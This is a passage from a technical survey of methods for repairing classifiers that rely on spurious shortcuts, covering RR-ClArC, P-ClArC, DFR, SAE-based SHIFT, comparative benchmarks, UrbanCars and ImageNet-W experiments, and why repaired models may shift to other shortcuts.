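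The constant λ controls how much accuracy on the training labels the developer will trade for insensitivity to the marked region. If no annotation exists, Ross and colleagues use similar penalties to produce several classifiers with different decision boundaries, which the developer can compare.

The penalty suits a cue that stays in one place, such as a hospital tag. Like masking, it can't isolate a colour cast. It also acts on the explanation rather than directly on the model's behaviour. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be manipulated to produce almost any attribution map while its predictions stay the same. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using the region. An input gradient describes only very small changes to a pixel, so a model could have a gradient near zero and still respond when the whole tag disappears.

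RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation, penalises sensitivity along a concept direction instead. The cue then need not occupy a fixed region, but the developer must estimate its direction, *v*, from labelled examples. The earlier X-ray example used the weights of a linear classifier for this. Delzer and Bender usually got better results from an alternative estimate by Pahde and colleagues:

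v = covariance(a, q) / variance(q)

Here *a* is an image's activations, and *q* is 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 otherwise. Because *q* is binary, the formula gives the average activations of images with the cue minus the average of those without it. All the images should come from one class, so that the difference does not also contain the core feature.

With *g* for the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, the new objective is:

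total loss = classification loss + λ × (g · v)²

The dot product g · v is the same calculation that scored the X-rays for pacemakers. The bird classifier's score was three times the beak unit plus twice the watermark unit, so its gradient is (3, 2). The watermark direction is (0, 1), so g · v is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Fine-tuning can remove the penalty by reducing the watermark's weight to zero without changing the beak's weight. In a task with many classes, the developer can apply the penalty only to the classes where the cue is illegitimate. However, the method requires a long search for good settings. Delzer and Bender tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million, and the best settings for one dataset could fail on another.

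### Projecting the direction out of the activations

P-ClArC, the projective version, removes the cue from the activations. It inserts an extra step into the network that replaces each image's activations *a* with

a' = a − v(v · (a − m))

where *v* has length 1 and *m* is the average of the activations of artefact-free examples. The step measures how far the image lies from the artefact-free average along the cue's direction, then subtracts that distance.

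Suppose the first of two activations tracks the watermark and the second tracks the core feature. Let a = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and m = (1, 0). Then:

- a − m = (2, 4)
- v · (a − m) = 1 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 2
- a' = (3, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4)

The watermark value drops from 3 to 1, the average for artefact-free images, and the core feature stays at 4. Every image now has the same watermark value, so the later layers can't use it to tell the classes apart.

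The calculation goes wrong if the estimated direction contains some of the core feature. With v = (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 4 and a' is (−0.2, 1.6), so the projection has removed more than half of the evidence the classifier should rely on. This is more likely when the developer has few minority examples to estimate *v* from, or when the chosen layer does not represent the cue and the core feature separately.

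P-ClArC was designed for an artefact that occurs in only one class. In that case it may need no further training, because the original classifier already handles artefact-free images correctly. In other cases, the developer fine-tunes the layers after the projection and freezes those before it. If the earlier layers could change, they might encode the artefact in a new direction that the projection doesn't cover. A related method, A-ClArC, moves every image to the average of the examples *with* the artefact. It always requires fine-tuning, since the classifier would otherwise assign every image to the artefact's class.

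Projection is a good choice when a developer wants a repair that uses few resources and the cue has a clear direction. It is less suitable when the cue is a shortcut for one class and legitimate evidence for another, because it removes the cue from every image.

### Retraining only the last layer

In many classifiers, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) freezes everything below this layer and refits its weights on a small dataset with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network to detect the core feature and that only the last layer's weights are wrong. The bird classifier already has the beak unit but gives the watermark too much weight, so refitting the last layer is enough. DFR could not fix the classifier this way if no activation distinguished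 the beaks, because refitting the weights does not create new activations.

The balanced set should contain only images that the network did not see in its original training. A network that has memorised its few minority images classifies them correctly for the wrong reason, so their loss is close to zero and fine-tuning on them hardly changes the weights. In the DFR experiments, the balanced set was about a quarter the size of the training set. When a developer can set aside enough images from every group, DFR is probably the first repair to try, since it takes a few minutes and adds no special settings to tune.

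### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

All these repairs start from a named cue. Another approach is to list the internal features a classifier depends on and have a person delete those that are irrelevant to the task. *FIND* (2020) tried this with text classifiers before SAEs were available, but some features mixed relevant and irrelevant cues. For abusive-language detection, the researchers disabled an average of 12 of 30 features based on crowd workers' judgements, and gender bias increased. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered. Disabling every feature that involved gendered words, 18 on average, reduced the bias on nearly every measure, but some of those features had also been detecting abuse.

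SAE features are meant to separate such mixtures. The SHIFT procedure in *Sparse Feature Circuits* applies them to the biographies described earlier, in an extreme version of the task. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and two of the four groups were empty. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT proceeds as follows:

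1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the influential ones.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features, and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

The effect of a feature on one biography is

effect = loss with the feature set to zero − loss with the feature as it is

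Computing this for each of many thousands of features would take too long, so the researchers approximated it with the gradient of the loss, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features to inspect, and they deleted 55 of them.

On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after further training, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, and to 52.0% after further training, where 50% means no relation. The choice of which kind of unit to switch off mattered a good deal. When the researchers instead used the balanced data to find the 55 ordinary neurons most responsible for the gender bias and switched those off, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

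SHIFT is attractive when no minority examples exist and a person can recognise illegitimate features. Its advocates say it can be used even when nobody knows the cue in advance. The experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because the people who judged the features had designed the task around gender.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Gemma-2 models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier on how closely the model's activations match a list of named concepts, and sparse probing trains one on a few SAE features.

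| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Training on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

In the small model, deletion produced most of the gain. In the 2-billion-parameter model, deletion left worst-group accuracy below 50%, and the optional retraining produced most of the gain. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data, so retraining presumably succeeded because the deletions had removed most of the gender information from the classifier's input. In the largest model, the simpler methods did as well as SHIFT. Yin and colleagues also replaced SHIFT's search for influential features with a regression that favours short lists. On the largest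 model, this cut computing time from 908 to 107 seconds and gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.5% after retraining. Neither time includes reading the features.

### How much the autoencoder matters

SHIFT can remove only the information that the SAE has separated into features. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SAEs specialised for rare concepts raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5%. These SAEs captured information that the general SAE had left in its error term, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

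Researchers have automated the test so that they can compare many SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. Scores before and after the language model filtered the features correlated strongly (r = 0.81), so much of the benefit came from picking influential features, whether or not the judge could interpret them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes a similar measure called spurious correlation removal. It involves training a classifier on biased data, deleting a fixed number of features associated with the shortcut, and measuring how much accuracy on the intended task recovers. For most designs, larger SAEs scored worse. One likely reason is that a larger SAE splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so deleting 20 of them leaves others in place.

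These rankings now look doubtful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark, which Chanin had helped write. One test used artificial activations with known features and included a perfect SAE built from those features. With 10 deletions, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). On a real language model, scores sometimes fell as an SAE's training progressed. Chanin recommends abandoning the measure. The audit doesn't undermine SHIFT's accuracies on balanced biographies, which researchers measured directly, but it leaves developers with little guidance on which SAE to use.

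The idea also works on images, with labels in place of human judgement. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained SAEs on the last-layer activations of two image networks. They calculated how strongly each SAE feature correlated with the presence of the shortcut, set the top 1% of features to zero, and left the classifier otherwise unchanged. One task was to recognise malignant skin tumours when coloured bandages appeared on half of the benign examples and almost none of the malignant ones. The other was Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent with 25 and 200 labelled images per group.

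| Task and network | No repair | DFR, 25 | SAE, 25 | DFR, 200 | SAE, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |

With 25 labels per group, deleting features beat DFR in three of the four cases, and by a very large margin for skin tumours in ResNet50. With 200 labels per group, DFR matched or beat deleting features in three of the four. Deleting features also worked when all the labelled images came from one class. On the skin task, ResNet50 reached 74.3% using labelled images of only benign tumours, some with bandages and some without. DFR can't run on such data because it has to fit the boundary between the classes.

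### Comparing the repairs on the same faulty models

Most papers test their own method on their own choice of data. Delzer and Bender applied five repairs to the same faulty classifiers, in conditions meant to resemble medical work. They used five datasets:

- **Squares:** artificial images in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
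- **CelebA Smiling:** the smile task with the watermark.
- **CelebA Blond:** hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue samples with or without breast cancer, where the shortcut is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at an early or later stage of growth, where the shortcut is their size.

The first four came in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. The symmetric version had the 2-to-98 split of the watermark example, which left two minority groups of 8 training images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, which left one minority group of 8. Follicles had 1,507 images in all and was naturally imbalanced, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

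The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of the nine datasets and then repaired each network. The table shows average group accuracy, which is the unweighted mean over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The last row shows the averages over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
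|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
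| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
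| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

The three methods that use explanations or concept directions (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD was the most consistent, with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two more. The advantage was smaller for worst-group accuracy, where CFKD was barely ahead of RR-ClArC on average and P-ClArC was no better than Group DRO. No method was safe on every dataset, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 even CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not explain this because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic.

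The set-up also favoured CFKD. To make the experiments repeatable, the researchers replaced its human teacher with a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD received almost unbiased feedback while the other methods had only group labels. DFR had to reuse images from the original training set, which its developers advise against, and in most cases the faulty network already classified DFR's 32 fine-tuning images perfectly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that was already trained. Bender had also helped to devise CFKD. The ranking is good evidence about repairs with very few minority images, but DFR and Group DRO have done well in other studies with several hundred.

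### When the group labels come from clustering

True group labels are rarely available for a newly discovered shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, already knowing which cue they were looking for.

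SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the bold-watermark group, but only 6 belonged there. Other features sometimes dominated the clusters. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar that stood out more than the colour cast, and the Blond images tended to group by background colour instead of gender. The next table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones.

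| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

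Results usually got worse, as expected. But RR-ClArC gained 7 points on symmetric Squares and P-ClArC lost 9 on asymmetric Squares, even though the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Changes of that size must come mostly from chance, so a difference of a few points in either table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Why it is hard to choose the best repaired model

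Much of this chance arises when the developer chooses among repaired models. For P-ClArC, the developer must choose a layer and a method for estimating the direction, and for RR-ClArC also the size and form of the penalty. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. Except in Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images, so a single image could change this average by 12.5 points.

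Suppose 100 combinations each produce a poor model that classifies 40% of minority images correctly. With two minority groups, the validation set contains four such images. A poor model gets all four right with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so two or three of the 100 should get a perfect score on them. A good model that is right 80% of the time gets all four right with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it will probably score below the luckiest poor model. Trying more combinations increases the chance that a poor model scores perfectly.

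In the experiments, validation did not always select the model that did best on test data. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best on test data when the projection came after layer 6, but layer 1 scored best on the validation set. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on test data, while the same settings with a different estimate of the direction would have given 81.1%. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, mislabelled validation images led to the selection of an RR-ClArC model that scored 57.0%, although the repair had succeeded in another of the top 20 candidates, which did about as well as the best model trained with true labels.

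DFR and Group DRO were less affected because they have few settings, which leaves fewer chances for a poor model to score well by luck. CFKD avoids using the minority images by measuring feedback accuracy, the share of its counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This share should rise towards 100% as the classifier stops relying on the shortcut. For the other methods, collecting more validation images from the minority groups may help most. With 50 images in a group instead of two, a model that is right 40% of the time has almost no chance of scoring 80%.

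## Testing whether the repair held or the model moved to another shortcut

Suppose a dataset with two equally common classes contains three cues. A watermark matches the label in 98% of the images, the background in 95%, and the core feature, as well as the learner can detect it, in 90%. The learner is very simple and uses only the cue that best predicts the label. A developer can test whether it uses a cue by randomising that cue, for instance by giving each test image the background of another image picked at random. Accuracy falls to 50% if the learner relied on the cue and otherwise stays the same.

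| Cues removed from training | Cue the learner uses | Ordinary test | Watermark randomised | Background randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Watermark | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Watermark | Background | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Watermark and background | Core feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who knows only about the watermark will run only the watermark test. The repair raises the score on that test from 50% to 95%, so it appears to have worked, but the model now relies on the background instead. It scores 50% on the background test, which it passed before the repair. The model relies on the core feature only when both cues are removed, and that version has the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three models.

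### Two planted shortcuts in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether real networks behave like this. Its dataset, UrbanCars, contains composite pictures with a car in the middle, a background, and a smaller object to the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a stop sign. Country cars have forest roads and cows at the same rates. The researchers chose the two cues independently, so both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images, or 10 of the 4,000 in each class.

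Worst-group accuracy usually covers only the rare images in which both cues mislead, so it can't show whether a model relies more on one shortcut as it relies less on another. The researchers therefore measured how far accuracy fell from ordinary accuracy in three cases: when only the background misleads, when only the object misleads, and when both mislead. The table gives these drops in percentage points, averaged over six training runs. A negative number means accuracy rose. "Equal groups" means discarding images until every group is the same size as the smallest.

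| Repair | Shortcut labels used | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None in training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Equal groups | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
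| Equal groups | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Equal groups | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With labels for one shortcut, every repair reduced the damage from that shortcut and increased the damage from the other. The worst case was equal groups with object labels, where the accuracy drop from a misleading background grew from about 15 points to 60. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, had the smallest effect on both shortcuts, although here it had to reuse training images. Labels for both shortcuts removed the trade-off, but they left equal groups with only 80 training images, and ordinary accuracy fell sharply.

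Some methods try to avoid needing labels by guessing which training examples are the exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the first model's mistakes appear 100 times as often. After one pass through UrbanCars, the first model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly images with misleading backgrounds, and the second model's accuracy dropped 8.1 points on misleading backgrounds and 13.3 on misleading objects. When the first model trained for two passes, its answers matched each cue about 71% of the time, and the second model's accuracy dropped 23.3 points on misleading backgrounds and 5.3 on misleading objects, so the extra pass changed which shortcut got worse.

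### A watermark in ImageNet

The same researchers found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of box factories. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. To measure the effect, they made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a translucent Chinese watermark across every image. The watermark lowered a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images were also affected, but less.

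Part of the overall fall may come from the watermark covering the object. A watermark in English letters, which hardly resembles the original, still lowered ResNet-50's score by about 6 points. The rise on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut, since covering a box shouldn't make it easier to recognise.

ImageNet classifiers also rely on texture and background, so the researchers could check three shortcuts at once. They altered the training images to break one cue at a time and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table shows the drop in accuracy when the cue is altered, except in the carton column, which shows the gain from adding a watermark.

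| Training images | Watermark | Carton gain | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture changed | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background changed | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Changing the texture or background reduced reliance on that cue and seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. A plausible reason is that restyling a picture keeps the outlines of the watermark's characters and can make them stand out more, while changing the background doesn't remove the watermark, which lies over the object. But the effects are small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 6-point rise in carton gain amounts to three photographs. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

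### Last Layer Ensemble

The bottom row of the ImageNet table shows the researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble. It trains one last layer for the original images and one for each kind of alteration, all on top of a shared network. A small classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. This design is meant to keep the alterations from interfering with each other. Averaging the outputs equally instead increased the watermark drop from 6.2 to 17.8 points.

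On UrbanCars the method kept ordinary accuracy at 96.7% and cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It used no shortcut labels, but the researchers knew both shortcuts and had exact outlines for cutting out the cars and objects. On ImageNet it reduced every measure of shortcut reliance, though most of the texture drop remained. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) objects that the approach depends on hand-made alterations and mainly suits synthetic benchmarks.

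### What has changed since

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports much better results on UrbanCars. Its method, PEEL, tries edits such as swapping an image's background and keeps those that shift the model's score more than irrelevant edits do. It checks a sample of the edited images to confirm that the class hasn't changed, then retrains the model on edited images. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0% without repair, 80.5% with Group DRO, 86.9% with DFR and 94.1% with PEEL. The PEEL edits in this test were exact, because the benchmark assembles its images from separate parts. When image generators made the edits instead, accuracy was 72.0%, mainly because many edits failed to change the shortcut.

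Repairing two known shortcuts together is now feasible if a developer can edit both precisely. Shortcuts that are unknown or hard to edit are still a problem, and some recent repairs make models worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) applied three methods that use a language model's description of the bias to remove unwanted information from a frozen model's activations. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 38.7% without repair to between 3.2% and 11.3%, depending on the method. Ordinary accuracy also fell.

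Similar side effects occur outside image classification. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) studied four kinds of social bias in ten language models and found that reducing one kind often made another worse. But *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that several methods for reducing bias on one personal attribute worsened bias on others by no more than 5%.

### A wider gap doesn't always mean more reliance

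Alavi also explains mathematically why a model can get worse on one group when a developer repairs a different shortcut. In this simplified account, the core feature and each shortcut add to the score when they point to the right class and subtract from it when they point to the wrong class. The answer is right if the total is above zero. For example, the core feature might count for 3, the background for 4 and the object for 2.

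| Images | Before repair | Object cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |
| Only the object misleads | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, right | 3 + 4 = 7, right |
| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |

After the repair, the model gets images with misleading backgrounds wrong, so its background gap has widened, even though the background counts for 4 both before and after. The gap widened because the object had been offsetting the misleading background, and the repair removed that effect. In the three-cue example, by contrast, the learner switched to a cue it had ignored. Both changes produce the same fall in accuracy, so we can't use Li and colleagues' gaps to determine how much of each happened in UrbanCars.

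A developer can distinguish lost support from a switch to another shortcut by measuring how far the score moves when the background changes. In Alavi's model, this shift stays the same when support is lost but grows after a switch. Retraining can rescale all the scores, so it is sensible to compare this shift with the one caused by changing the core feature.

The theory also predicts that removing more shortcuts never reduces the lowest total, though some groups may do worse. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, and removing the watermark cue lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, to 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and to 98.2%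 with both removed.

Accuracy can fall much further when there are more shortcuts. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with eight planted shortcuts, then removed four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on the groups where only the remaining four were misleading.

### Why reliance moves

Networks tend to learn simple rules over complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Networks trained on these images scored 100% using only the digits. Randomising the photographs had no effect, although a network trained on the photographs alone could reach 95.4%.

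Another experiment used artificial data in which a simple cue predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex cues predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed that cue, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100%. This result is the best reason to expect a repaired model to move to another shortcut, because it shows that a network can completely ignore a usable cue while an easier one is available, then learn it once the easier one is gone. Nothing in this process favours the core feature over a second shortcut.

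Unlike the learner in the three-cue example, a real network does not always rely on the most predictive cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. A background usually covers more pixels than the object in front of it, so it is a likely next shortcut.

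Cues that carry the same information also compete. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images where two properties predicted the label equally well. One property was always much easier to read from the trained network's activations than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, the same order as in an untrained network. The less readable property was sometimes harder to read than before training. A developer can therefore roughly guess the next shortcut by checking which remaining cue is easiest to extract.

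Removing a weak shortcut may make a model rely more on a strong one. *MiMu* (2025) found that a network trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut generalised better than one trained with the background shortcut alone, apparently because some of its reliance had shifted from the background to the watermark.

### When the repair holds

DFR assumes that the core feature is already in the network's activations and only needs more weight. This often holds, which is a reason for optimism. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds that had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. When they trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and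 94% on images with grey backgrounds. A network trained on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the networks trained with backgrounds had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

A network that has already learned the right cue doesn't need to learn a new one after a repair. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that even Group DRO, which can retrain the whole network, improves results mostly by learning better last-layer weights for existing features.

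But the Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the images of digits and vehicles. They could still recover the vehicle accurately from the activations when the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of training images, but not when it matched in every image. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut.

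Retraining only the last layer (DFR) came close to full retraining in one of Alavi's experiments and fell far short in another. On Waterbirds with a watermark, where the network was pretrained, DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.2% from retraining everything. On cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, where the network had trained from scratch, DFR gave 19.0% and retraining everything gave 71.3%. A developer can try DFR first to check whether the network has learned the core feature. If worst-group accuracy stays low, it probably hasn't.

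A repair can also hold without removing every shortcut, as long as the remaining ones are weak enough. In Alavi's model, every group is safe once the core feature has more weight than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example with weights of 3, 4 and 2, removing the background (4) is enough, because the core feature (3) outweighs the remaining shortcut (2).

Even a complete repair may leave accuracy that looks disappointing. On cats and dogs, the unrepaired network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on its worst group. With all four shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the maximum of about 73% achievable from the animals alone.

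### A test procedure

A developer can first test the model on images where each known shortcut is misleading on its own, then on images where several are misleading together. Each of *k* shortcuts can be misleading or not, which gives 2*ᵏ* combinations, or 256 for eight shortcuts. Natural photographs rarely cover them all, so the developer usually has to edit images. *RoentMod* (2025) does this for chest X-rays by adding a single disease to an image of a healthy patient. Every model tested then changed its predictions for other diseases too. Some of those changes could be reasonable, since diseases occur together.

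Recording the change in the model's score is better than counting changed answers. With eight redundant shortcuts, altering one seldom changed an answer because the other seven outweighed it, and counting changed answers found no shortcut in three of Alavi's five training runs. Measuring scores found all eight. The comparison also needs a placebo, such as replacing one lake background with another, because any large edit can change the score. When Alavi compared edits only with minor changes such as flipping the image, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos. It flagged none when the comparison used placebos of the same kind.

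How much a repair helps also depends on how strongly the shortcut is linked to the class in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared repairs on handwritten digits with an added shortcut. The repairs gave no substantial gain when the link was at 85% or below, and clearer gains at 95% and 98%. A repair that shows no benefit on one dataset may therefore work on another where the shortcut is stronger, and success at 98% is little evidence that the repair would help against a weaker shortcut.

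The next test uses data from a different source, where shortcuts that nobody has listed may no longer predict the label. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of source. Accuracy may fall because the new patients are harder to diagnose, even if the model uses no shortcut. It may also stay stable after a failed repair if the new source contains the same shortcut. For example, chest drains appear in X-rays from many hospitals, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a large collection of web images as well as in ImageNet.

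A developer should then repeat the search for shortcuts on the repaired model, because the repair has changed the model and a strong cue may have hidden a weaker one. In one of Alavi's runs on Waterbirds, an automated search found the watermark only after the background had been dealt with. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that when there are several shortcuts, a measure of how easily a network learns a cue can miss the one learned later. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) repaired a skin-cancer classifier for pen marks, then plasters, then rulers, and kept the earlier penalties in place so that the model wouldn't relearn an old shortcut. A SpRAy cluster of images with plasters disappeared after the repair, which suggests that the repair worked for plasters, but a developer should also look for new clusters.

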